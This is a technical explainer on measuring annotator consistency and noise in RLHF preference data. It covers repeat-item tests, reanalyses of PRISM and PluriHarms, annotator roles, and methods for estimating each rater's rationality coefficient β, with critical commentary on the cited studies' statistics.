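Low agreement between people may simply mean that each person is unsure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with ten participants who compared chatbot answers to their own questions. Three days later, they judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of all pairs, including 74% of the 46 where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, chance could easily explain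 the gap, but the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more switching when two options have similar rewards.

Repeating an item after a few days is one of four tests that Ghafouri and colleagues describe:

| Consistency over | What the annotator judges | What the log needs | What a low score may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The same item again | Annotator and item IDs, session, time | No settled opinion, or two almost equal options |
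| Wording | The same question in different words | The exact text and a label linking the versions | The answer depends on the phrasing |
| Order | The same two answers with the sides swapped | Screen positions on both occasions | A habit of picking one side |
| Related items | Different items about one value, such as privacy | A label for the value each item concerns | No coherent position, or items that are less alike than the researcher thought |

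A person's consistency score across time, wording and order is the share of item pairs on which they give the same answer twice. Two ratings within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale can count as the same answer. For related items, the consistency score is the correlation between the person's answers.

Someone who always clicks left will score 100% for consistency if repeated items keep the same layout, and zero if their sides are swapped. When an item is repeated with its sides swapped, a changed answer could come from a habit of clicking one side or from inconsistent judgment. To tell these apart, a study needs to repeat some items in the original layout and others with the sides swapped.

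Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't remember their answer. Repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project adds about $250. The researchers also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough for only a rough estimate of how often someone agrees with themselves. If someone gives the same answer on 14 of 20 repeated items (70%), the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Twenty repeats may expose a person who guesses on easy items, but they cannot rank ordinary annotators.

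None of the four tests can detect when people understand the question differently from each other but each apply their own understanding consistently. If Anna reads "helpful" as "informative" and Ben reads it as "emotionally supportive", both can pass every test, because the tests compare each person only with themselves.

Comparing Anna's answers with Ben's would show that they disagree, but not why. To find out, a researcher can interview them about how they reached their answers. With enough people, the researcher can also look for items that two groups answer differently even though their other answers are similar, a pattern psychologists call differential item functioning. If everyone reads "helpful" as Anna does, agreement will also be high, and only the interviews are likely to expose the problem.

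### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues used existing data to argue that many annotations do not express a real preference. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost random replies. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a slightly different question may lead to a different preference.

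In PRISM, people talked to language models and scored the models' replies. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in both datasets for similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used software that converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculates how similar two lists are, with 1 as the maximum. They set the similarity threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and at 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

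By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures include many pairs in which a different rating was reasonable.

PRISM matched prompts, but people scored the replies. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the other 71, the person scored two different replies, and one may have been better. The percentage of inconsistent pairs also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. An appendix to the paper reports that 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent in a wider pool at the same threshold.

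The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the other asked about teenagers aged 14 to 16. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

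The other three pairs give better evidence, because the researchers judged the two versions in each to have the same meaning. On these, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the group rated the first version 15 points higher on average, so people may have seen a real difference between the two. The most convincing pair is two questions about finding security flaws in an app. Their average ratings were almost identical (48 and 49), which suggests that the group saw no difference in harm, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart.

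#### The 44 repeated items

To rule out differences in content, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers then sorted the cases by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" received 10, 50 and 100 from one person |
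| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or inattention) | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement received 63 and 85 |

These 44 cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to identical text, but not how often. The table includes only cases whose scores were at least 15 points apart. Estimating a rate would also require a count of the identical items that people scored consistently. The paper notes this limitation.

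The categories are the researchers' interpretations. They called a case a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible preference that would explain the scores. They could think of none for greetings so, unsurprisingly, all 18 cases with generic content were put in that category. But an annotator who compared the greeting with better or worse replies they had just seen could have given the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe the annotators' thinking directly.

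#### The verdicts that flipped

The finding that removing inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of harm verdicts relies on another measure, the inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm or privacy. The ratio is the variation in one person's ratings within a theme, divided by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within the theme as anywhere else. The researchers treat low ratios as a sign of stable preferences.

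People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between ratio and average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive.

A simpler explanation is that someone who finds most prompts about child harm extremely harmful will give many scores near 100, where the scale leaves little room to vary. Dividing by the person's overall variation only partly corrects for this, because their scores may still spread out on milder themes. A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues deliberately chose prompts within each theme that range from harmless to clearly harmful, so an annotator who separates mild prompts from severe ones can get a high ratio, while one who gives everything in the theme 100 looks perfectly consistent. The ratio therefore depends on an annotator's strictness and ability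 to tell prompts apart, as well as on their instability.

The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. In the paper's simulation, groups of five annotators voted on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with groups drawn from all annotators, groups drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and groups drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, the 17 changes are 11%, and the two counts have to be added to come close to 18.6%. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed for almost two thirds of the prompts to be near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change the verdict.

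#### Replies to objections

Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections, with mixed success:

- **Better noise models could absorb the inconsistency.** They reply that a non-attitude should be thrown out, while a constructed preference still carries some information, and that one noise model cannot treat both properly. They add that the errors lean towards permissive verdicts, but this depends on the questionable inconsistency ratio.
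- **Errors average out in large datasets.** This holds for random errors, they reply, but not if many people react to the same wording in the same way. The reactor prompts are a possible example, if one accepts that the two versions mean the same thing.
- **The annotators were just inattentive.** They say that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content. Annotators' personal traits, on the other hand, predicted almost nothing.
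- **Retesting costs too much.** A small set of repeated items already helps, they reply, though nobody knows the minimum needed.
- **The problem may be rare or harmless in practice.** They accept that this is an open question, as is whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

Their case for including repeated items in new datasets is strong, partly because their own difficulties show how little one can learn without repeats. Their estimates of how often the problem occurs are much weaker.

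### Separating items, people and formats

Researchers often attribute disagreement to the item, the annotator or the task's design. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, uses these three sources as its main categories and notes that they can interact. Separating them requires holding two constant while changing the third.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, used nearly this design. They took 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, from a public Anthropic dataset and recruited 33 computer science students to judge them. The students rated each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two replies directly. Two students judged each conversation, each using both formats. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

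| | Same choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, choices inferred from their ratings | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two students, direct comparisons | 59% | 0.40 |
| One student, ratings against comparisons | 60% | 0.50 |

The two formats produced similar agreement, so this experiment doesn't support the common belief that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. More surprisingly, the same student's ratings and comparisons matched only about as often as two different students' comparisons did, although the kappa was somewhat higher.

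The items that caused strong disagreement also changed with the format. The two sets of disputed items had an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half of which would arise by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format, and that ratings and comparisons may measure different things.

They may be right, but the study has no group that repeated the same format. Students might have changed almost as many answers if they had made the same comparisons twice. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32% of their answers in three days. With two students per item, the measure of which items are disputed is also very noisy, so the overlap would be low even if some items were harder than others. A follow-up could fix both problems by having more people judge each item and having each person judge some items twice in the same format.

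Dsouza and Kovatchev also replaced the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Most pairs of models agreed strongly, with kappas above 0.8, but the models agreed only moderately with people. The items the models disagreed about were almost entirely different from the ones people disagreed about. High agreement among annotators of one kind is therefore weak evidence that another kind would agree with them.

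### Is disagreement error or information?

When training a reward model, developers often keep the majority's choice and discard the other answers as noise. Li and colleagues object that on questions such as what counts as harmful, the minority's answers reflect real differences in values.

Kraus and Kroll think that whether disagreement indicates a mistake depends on the task. If two people count how often the name Susan appears in a document and get different totals, at least one has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, both may be drawing on experience that the developer ought to know about. Even then, some of the disagreement will come from tiredness or unclear instructions.

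Forcing people to agree on a subjective question can ruin the measurement. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a study of television violence whose researchers worked hard to achieve high agreement. The resulting categories put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of home-video mishaps, at the same level of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in preference data. Annotators preferred different answers, and at least one felt strongly, in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. Three of the researchers read 50 such cases from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per case. They listed length as a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the chatbot's answers in only 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most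 disagreement reflects personal taste, and propose reward models that represent a range of opinions.

The annotators did not explain their choices to Zhang and colleagues, so these causes are informed guesses, and the three researchers agreed only moderately about them (kappa just under 0.6). The data also do not show that the annotators' tastes are stable. Someone who preferred the longer answer one day might prefer the shorter one a few days later.

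Repeating comparisons can help show whether two people disagree because they consistently differ or because each answers inconsistently. Suppose they agree on 60% of comparisons. If each gives the same answer 95% of the time when a comparison is repeated, they consistently differ in either their values or their reading of the question. If each repeats only 62% of their own answers, they disagree with each other hardly more than with themselves, and there is little evidence that their preferences differ.

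Even a consistent difference in judgement may or may not be an error, depending on why the developer asked for feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to decide, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have the authority to decide on the public's behalf.

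| Role | Example from Coyne | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Someone has misjudged what the developers want |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain song lyrics? | The community may be divided |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | The representatives disagree, as they are entitled to |

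Coyne argues that kappa and alpha are suitable quality checks for extension and for evidence about facts, because annotators in those roles should converge on one standard. In the other two roles, a developer who removes people for disagreeing also removes views the project set out to collect. Self-consistency is worth checking in every role. For example, if a representative's vote changes when the two answers swap sides, it is unclear whose will the vote expresses.

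The same question comes up in simulated environments. If two annotators disagree about which clip shows the higher game score, at least one of them is wrong. But disagreement about which robot walks more gracefully can be a matter of taste, so the developer has to decide whether to teach a single chosen style or find out what most people like.

Projects often leave the annotators' role unclear. Coyne places InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, mainly under extension, because OpenAI selected annotators partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. Yet OpenAI's instructions didn't make clear whose standard annotators should use to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless." Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why agreement is so often low. A project could easily test this by giving a random half of its annotators an instruction that names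 the standard, such as company policy or their own opinion, and checking whether they agree with each other more than the other half do.

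## Estimating how noisy each person's feedback is

The rationality coefficient β describes how large a difference in quality an annotator needs before choosing reliably. Agreement and self-consistency measure only how often answers match. A researcher can estimate β for each annotator if the log contains calibration items or several annotators judged the same items.

### Fitting β from calibration items

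Suppose every calibration item shows two game clips whose scores differ by one point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the higher-scoring clip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the β that makes the annotator's actual answers most probable. With equal gaps, this is the β at which the predicted probability equals the share of correct answers:

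β = ln(share correct / share wrong)

Someone who gets 80% right has a β of ln 4 = 1.39, and someone who gets 70% right has a β of 0.85.

If the gaps vary, a computer searches for the β that satisfies

sum of the gaps on correctly answered items = sum over all items of (gap × predicted probability of a correct answer)

For example, if a person gets 16 of 20 items right at a gap of 1 and 17 of 20 at a gap of 2, the left side is 16 × 1 + 17 × 2 = 50. The right side is also 50 when β is about 1.01.

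You can also check the model's predictions against the log. The annotator who is right 80% of the time at a gap of 1 should be right 94% of the time at a gap of 2, and the one who is right 70% of the time should rise to 84%. If accuracy rises much less than this, some of the errors probably have nothing to do with the gap, and the person may be clicking without looking.

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use a model that allows for such errors. Each rater makes a real judgement with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. Christiano and colleagues assumed something similar with their 10% of random answers, but they used the same percentage for everyone, while Aczel and colleagues estimate q for each person. The table compares two invented annotators who are equally accurate at a gap of 1:

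| Gap in score | Correct with β = 1.39 and no guessing | Correct with β = 2.56 and guessing on 30% of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 70% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 85% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 85% |

We can distinguish these two people only by their answers on items with large gaps. The distinction matters because clearer clips might help the first annotator, while the second needs a break or a reason to pay attention.

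An individual's β is hard to pin down. If all n items have the same gap, its standard error is roughly

1 / √(n × gap² × share correct × share wrong)

With 16 of 20 items correct at a gap of 1, β is 1.39 with a standard error of 0.56, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.5. With 80 of 100 correct, it runs from 0.9 to 1.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between an 80% annotator and a 70% annotator, a study needs about 300 items from each. Few studies can afford that many, so β is more useful for comparing groups or interfaces than for ranking individuals. (Decision times, the subject of the next section, can add information to each answer.)

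The choice of items also affects how precisely β can be estimated. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the most informative pairs have a quality gap at which the annotator answers correctly about 92% of the time. Near-ties and huge gaps reveal little about β, because everyone answers near-ties almost at random and almost everyone gets huge gaps right. A study still needs a few pairs at each extreme to check the model.

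Maximum likelihood gives an infinite β to someone who gets all 20 items right. The usual remedy is to start from a prior, an assumption about typical annotators, and adjust it using the person's answers. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for understanding emotions, uses a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1 and a prior with a mean of 0.83. When an annotator has given few answers, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior. The paper rightly describes the coefficient as a model estimate and not an independent measure of accuracy.

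### Calibrating each type of feedback

Researchers used to leave β at 1 or choose one plausible value for every kind of feedback. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proposed measuring it for each type. Their method begins with a calibration phase:

1. The researcher gives the person a known reward function, such as a number of points for each colour of tile on a grid.
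2. The person gives feedback as if those points were their own goal. They steer an agent across the grid, compare two routes, or say where the agent should have stopped.
3. For each type of feedback, a program finds the β that makes the person's choices most probable under the known reward.
4. The person then gives feedback about a reward that the robot does not know, and the robot uses the fitted β values to interpret it.

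#### Why overestimating β is worse

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice to err on the low side with three propositions. In a simple case that helps explain them, a robot considers two possible rewards equally likely. Clip A is better than clip B by one unit under the first reward, and B is better by one unit under the second. The person picks A.

For any positive β, a correct answer to a comparison has a higher likelihood under rewards that rank the two options correctly than under rewards that rank them the wrong way round. Proposition 1 goes further and states that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes, so a β that is too low does no harm. This is too strong, because the likelihood also depends on how far apart a reward puts the two options. Suppose the true reward puts A ahead by 0.1 and another candidate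 puts it ahead by 1. The person will pick A, but at β = 1 that choice has a probability of only 52% under the true reward, against 73% under the other, so the robot would favour the wrong reward.

According to Proposition 2, the robot becomes more confident as its assumed β increases. After the person picks A, the robot assigns a 73% probability to the reward that favours A if it assumes β = 1, and 99% if it assumes β = 5. If it assumes β = 0, it learns nothing from the choice and the probability stays at 50%.

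Proposition 3 shows that if a person picks an option that is worse by some gap, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β × gap), which shrinks exponentially as β rises. If A is worse than B by one unit, for example, the probability of choosing A is 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5. With a high β, one mistake can therefore outweigh several correct answers about smaller differences, and the robot learns the mistake as if it were true. A low β makes the robot learn slowly, but more answers can make up for that.

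#### Simulations

Ghosal and colleagues tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with four colours of tile. They fitted β from five answers for each of four calibration rewards, then had the robot infer a new reward from five more answers. They measured regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the robot misses by following its inferred reward. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than β = 1 and about the same regret as the true β.

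They also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. For people who were both short-sighted and overly focused on intense moments, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with people who were too optimistic about what would happen next. Their best-fitting β varied from one reward function to another, so the value fitted during calibration did not work for other reward functions.

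Underestimating β did little harm to behaviour in these tests, but it made the inferred reward values less accurate. It also did harm when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. In one simulation, comparisons had a β of 10 and demonstrations a β of 0.1. A robot that used β = 1 for both did not account for how much better the comparisons were. The advice to guess low is therefore safest when there is only one type of feedback.

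The best type of feedback to request depends on β, even when β is the same for every type. A demonstration is a choice from many possible behaviours, so it reveals a lot about the reward when the person is careful, but often little when the person is very noisy. With a comparison, the robot can pick two options whose difference matters, and in the simulations comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β.

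#### The study with seven people

Seven people aged 21 to 58 gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep sliding if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour. To test each reward, the researchers fitted β on the other four.

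| Feedback the robot used | p-value for fitted β against β = 1 |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Whichever type the robot chose to request | 0.0001 |

Fitting β improved results for demonstrations and when the robot chose the type of feedback. It made little difference for comparisons because people made so few mistakes in them. The p-values are probably too small, because the analysis appears to treat the 35 trials (five rewards for each of seven people) as independent. The study also can't establish that demonstrations are noisier than comparisons in general, because the researchers deliberately made one interface difficult and everyone completed the demonstrations first.

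Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that calibration requires a researcher to "incept" a reward function into someone's head. This is easy when people are judging coloured tiles but much harder when they are judging whether an answer is helpful. Calibration also measures how well people apply a rule they have just read, and they may be more or less consistent when they judge by their own standards.

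### Estimating β without right answers

If no ground-truth reward exists, a researcher can estimate the rewards and each annotator's β together. The researcher infers the rewards from the annotators' choices, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and annotators seem reliable if their choices fit the estimated rewards. This method is partly circular.

#### What the data can determine

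The Bradley-Terry probability depends on β multiplied by the difference in reward, so we can estimate only that product from the choices alone. Suppose Anna and Ben judge many pairs with the same unknown reward gap, and Anna picks the better option 80% of the time and Ben 70%. Anna's product is 1.39 and Ben's is 0.85. The gap could be 1, with β values of 1.39 and 0.85, or 2, with β values of 0.69 and 0.42. Both fit the data equally well, so we can conclude only that Anna's β is 1.64 times Ben's.

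The researcher therefore has to fix one value, for instance by setting the average β to 1 or giving the rewards a standard spread. β values from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same scale and comparable items.

Annotators also need to judge some of the same pairs. If Anna judged only one set of pairs and Ben only another, Ben's less predictable choices could mean that he is noisier or that his options were closer in quality. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that two conditions are enough to tell these explanations apart. The comparisons must connect all the items into one network, and shared comparisons between options of unequal reward must connect all the annotators. Anna and Carla don't need a pair in common if each shares one with Ben. The proof assumes that the choice probabilities are known exactly. A real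 study has to estimate them, so it needs far more than one shared pair for each link between annotators.

A negative β means someone tends to pick the option with the lower reward. They may have confused the two buttons or misread an instruction such as "pick the worse answer", or they may be sabotaging the project. Their answers are still useful, because a model can reverse them. But changing the sign of every β and every reward leaves all the probabilities the same, so the data can't show which group is answering backwards. Most methods assume the majority is right. Using a few calibration items to identify the group would be less risky, and would also fix the scale of β and the rewards.

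#### An algorithm for rewards and reliability

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, present an algorithm called BoRaEM. It alternates between estimating rewards and estimating reliability:

1. Start with a guess for every item's reward and every worker's β.
2. For each comparison, multiply the worker's β by the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. Call the result η and compute the weight κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or 1/4 if η is zero. These weights replace the awkward logistic curve with a quadratic one that is easy to maximise.
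3. Keep the rewards fixed and update each worker's β with the formula below, where d is the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one.
4. Keep every β fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards, then shift them so that they average zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle. Rescale the rewards to a standard spread, adjust every β to compensate, and return to step 2.

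β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κd²)

The numerator is positive if the worker mostly chose items with higher rewards and negative if they mostly chose items with lower ones. For example, suppose the rewards are known, every gap is 1, and a worker picks the better item 80 times out of 100. The sum of d is 80 − 20 = 60. Starting from β = 1, repeated updates give 1.30, 1.36 and 1.38, and approach ln 4 = 1.39, the same answer as before.

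No round makes the observed choices less probable, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best. Shejole and colleagues tested it on two datasets with known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers judged which of two people looked older, and in Passage, 624 workers judged which of two texts was harder to read. The table gives the share of item pairs each method ranked correctly.

| Method | FaceAge | Passage |
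|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry, same β for everyone | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| CrowdBT, an older method that estimates reliability | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On FaceAge, estimating each worker's reliability improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy questions, so there was little left to correct. BoRaEM had a clearer advantage in speed on this dataset, taking about 7 seconds compared with 138 for CrowdBT.

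The differences grew when the researchers added artificial spammers who answered at random, always chose one side or reversed their answers. When spammers made up as much as 44% of workers, BoRaEM and two related methods held up best, while the plain model got much worse.

Aczel and colleagues found the same pattern with real people. Their algorithm estimates how likely each answer is to be a real judgement. If a rater with q = 0.7 picks an option that has a 95% chance of winning under the current scores, the probability of a real judgement is 82%. If the option had only a 5% chance, the probability is 19%, so the vote counts for much less.

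Aczel and Theis tested the method on comparisons of 28 image-compression models. They repeatedly resampled the raters and checked whether the top-ranked model matched the one on an official leaderboard. With all the raters included, it matched 99% of the time using their method and 75% of the time using a similar one that treated everyone as equally reliable. With only raters who had passed vision and display checks, it matched at least 98% of the time using either method. They disclose that they worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of rater evaluation and paid for the data collection. Their method has no equivalent of a negative β, so it can give less weight to someone who answers backwards but can't reverse their answers.

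These methods improve a ranking when some annotators are bad, but help little when all of them are good. They can't detect an error that most annotators share, such as a preference for assertive answers, and may assign a low β to the one person who checks the facts.

#### Learning whom to trust while training an agent

BoRaEM gives each item its own reward, which works for a fixed set of photographs but not for an agent that keeps producing new behaviour. TriTrust-PBRL, by Hosseini and colleagues, combines the same idea with a neural reward model and gives each expert a trust value that plays the role of β. Training raises this value if the expert's answers match the current reward model's predictions, lowers it below zero if they consistently contradict those predictions, and tends to pull it towards zero if they are unrelated.

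Since the reward model and the trust values depend on each other, the starting point strongly affects the result. The method starts with equal trust for everyone and a reward model that scores everything zero, so the first update works much like a majority vote. The table shows how often the method learned the right reward rather than its reverse in 200 simulated runs for each group of experts.

| Experts | Reward model starts at zero | Reward model starts with large random scores |
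|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When most experts give reversed answers, the careful start reliably produces the wrong reward. The method then treats those experts as accurate and flips the honest expert's answers.

On Sweep-Into, a simulated robot-arm task, one of four experts was always more likely to choose the worse clip. The new method reached a success rate of about 85%. A method that filters out suspicious comparisons reached roughly half that, and one that gave all experts equal weight stayed near zero. On a simulated walking task with little feedback, an expert with reversed preferences was often more useful than one who answered at random, because the method could flip the reversed answers.

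All the experts in these experiments were computer programs with a fixed β of 1, 0 or −1. Real annotators are probably less consistent, since someone may be reliable on one topic and confused on another. The experts in the robot experiments also had no comparisons in common, so the proof about shared items does not apply to those experiments. Only the shared reward model linked the experts' separate sets of clips, and it may not carry enough information from one set to another.

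The more serious danger is that an annotator who consistently disagrees with the others may have a legitimate preference. If four annotators like brief answers and a fifth likes detailed ones, the fifth may get a negative trust value, and the method will then count each of their votes for detail as a vote for brevity. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing answers is appropriate only if everyone has the same underlying goal. In Coyne's terms, reversing answers might be suitable when annotators extend the developer's judgement, but it would be indefensible when they represent the public.

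### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

With ratings, some apparent noise comes from people using the same numbers differently. One person's 60 may be another's 80. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after the reward model has been trained, by fitting a line for each rater:

rating = slope × reward model's score + offset + random error

The offset describes how generously the person rates, and the slope describes how much their ratings change as the reward model's score changes. Neither is the same as β. A person who uses the whole scale but rates erratically has both a large slope and a large random error.

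A line fitted to only a few ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each person's slope and offset towards the average of all raters. The weight on the person's own estimate is

weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much the true values vary between people and V is the uncertainty of this person's estimate. If the two are equal, the result lies halfway between the person's own value and the average. If more ratings cut V to a quarter of τ², the person's own value gets 80% of the weight.

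Raj tested this on 0-to-100 ratings from 1,394 people in PRISM. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with PEBS, which is 8.6% lower than with the shared line. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which capture how generously or strictly each person rates. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%.

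The model correctly predicted which of two replies a person preferred 68.3% of the time, both before and after the correction. The correction could not change this figure because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores. A person's offset cancels out when they compare two replies, so researchers who collect comparisons avoid the offset problem.

PEBS needs about five ratings per person to beat the shared line, and with around three it does worse. It also increased the error for 28.1% of raters. This is especially likely for people with unusual rating habits and few ratings, because the method pulls their estimates hardest towards the average. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters when their extreme opinions matter to a decision.

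### Predicting β from several factors

A separate β for every person on every task would need an enormous number of calibration items. Metz and colleagues propose in *RLHF-Blender* to build β from the factors that influence it:

β = α(type) × β(type) + α(task) × β(task) + α(progress) × β(progress) + …

Each β on the right is the contribution of one factor, such as the type of feedback, and each α is a weight. A suggested simplification is to use equal weights, so with three factors each α is 1/3.

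With five types of feedback, four tasks and three stages of training, there are 60 combinations to measure, but a sum of separate effects needs only ten free values. The sum could also predict β for combinations that nobody has tested, and a system could adjust β as the agent improves. To find the contribution of one factor, Metz and colleagues would hold it fixed and average over all the others, but they concede that this is generally infeasible as the number of factors grows. Their proposal is a sketch, and they did not fit it to data.

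Its main omission is interactions between factors. If comparisons help novices a great deal and experts hardly at all, no single number for "comparison" is right for both groups. The equal-weight version also cannot represent a single factor that makes the feedback useless. Suppose the clips are too blurred to judge, so β(task) is 0, while the other two factors are 2 each. The average is 1.33, which predicts 79% correct answers at a gap of 1, but people can only guess, so they will get about 50%.

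If a researcher estimates the effects from data without constraints, the sum can also fall below zero. Starting from a β of 1.0, penalties of 0.5 for a hard task, 0.4 for an awkward interface and 0.3 for tiredness give −0.2. The formula would then predict that tired people prefer the worse option, when tiredness should at most make them guess. The weights also can't be estimated separately from the effects, because doubling an α and halving its β leaves their product, and so the fit to the data, unchanged.

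A regression on the logarithm of β avoids several of these problems. The following version is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result:

ln β = 0.69 − 0.36 × novice − 0.69 × cluttered − 0.22 × novice × cluttered + personal difference

"Novice" and "cluttered" are 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. Adding effects on the logarithmic scale multiplies β, so β always stays positive. The table leaves out the personal difference.

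| Annotator and clip | β | Correct at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear clip | 2.0 | 88% |
| Novice, clear clip | 2.0 × 0.7 = 1.4 | 80% |
| Expert, cluttered clip | 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 73% |
| Novice, cluttered clip | 2.0 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 64% |

The factor of 0.8 is the interaction, which means that clutter hurts novices more than it hurts experts. To fit the model, we substitute this expression for β into the Bradley-Terry formula and maximise the likelihood of all the calibration answers together. Fitting each person's β first and then taking logarithms would fail for anyone with a perfect score or a score of 50% or less.

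Using the logarithm of β rules out values of zero or below, so a researcher should look for people who guess or answer backwards before fitting the regression. The regression also can't separate confounded effects, such as those of inexperience and clutter when only novices saw the cluttered clips.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model on PRISM together with a second model that predicts β from facts about the annotator and the context. It reports substantial differences in β between groups. However, PRISM has no ground-truth reward, so a group's low β may mean that its members answer carelessly or that they want something different from the majority.

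Developers can use a predicted β to decide how much each answer should count in training. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each comparison according to how reliable the answer is likely to be. When an answer probably reflects a bias, a low β reduces its influence without discarding the answer.

### When the known score is the wrong yardstick

A ground-truth reward may leave out something that people care about, which can make a perfectly consistent annotator look very noisy. For example, if an annotator always prefers the smoother of two robot movements, and the smoother one has the higher reward in only 60 of 100 pairs with a reward gap of 1, the fitted β is ln(60/40) = 0.41.

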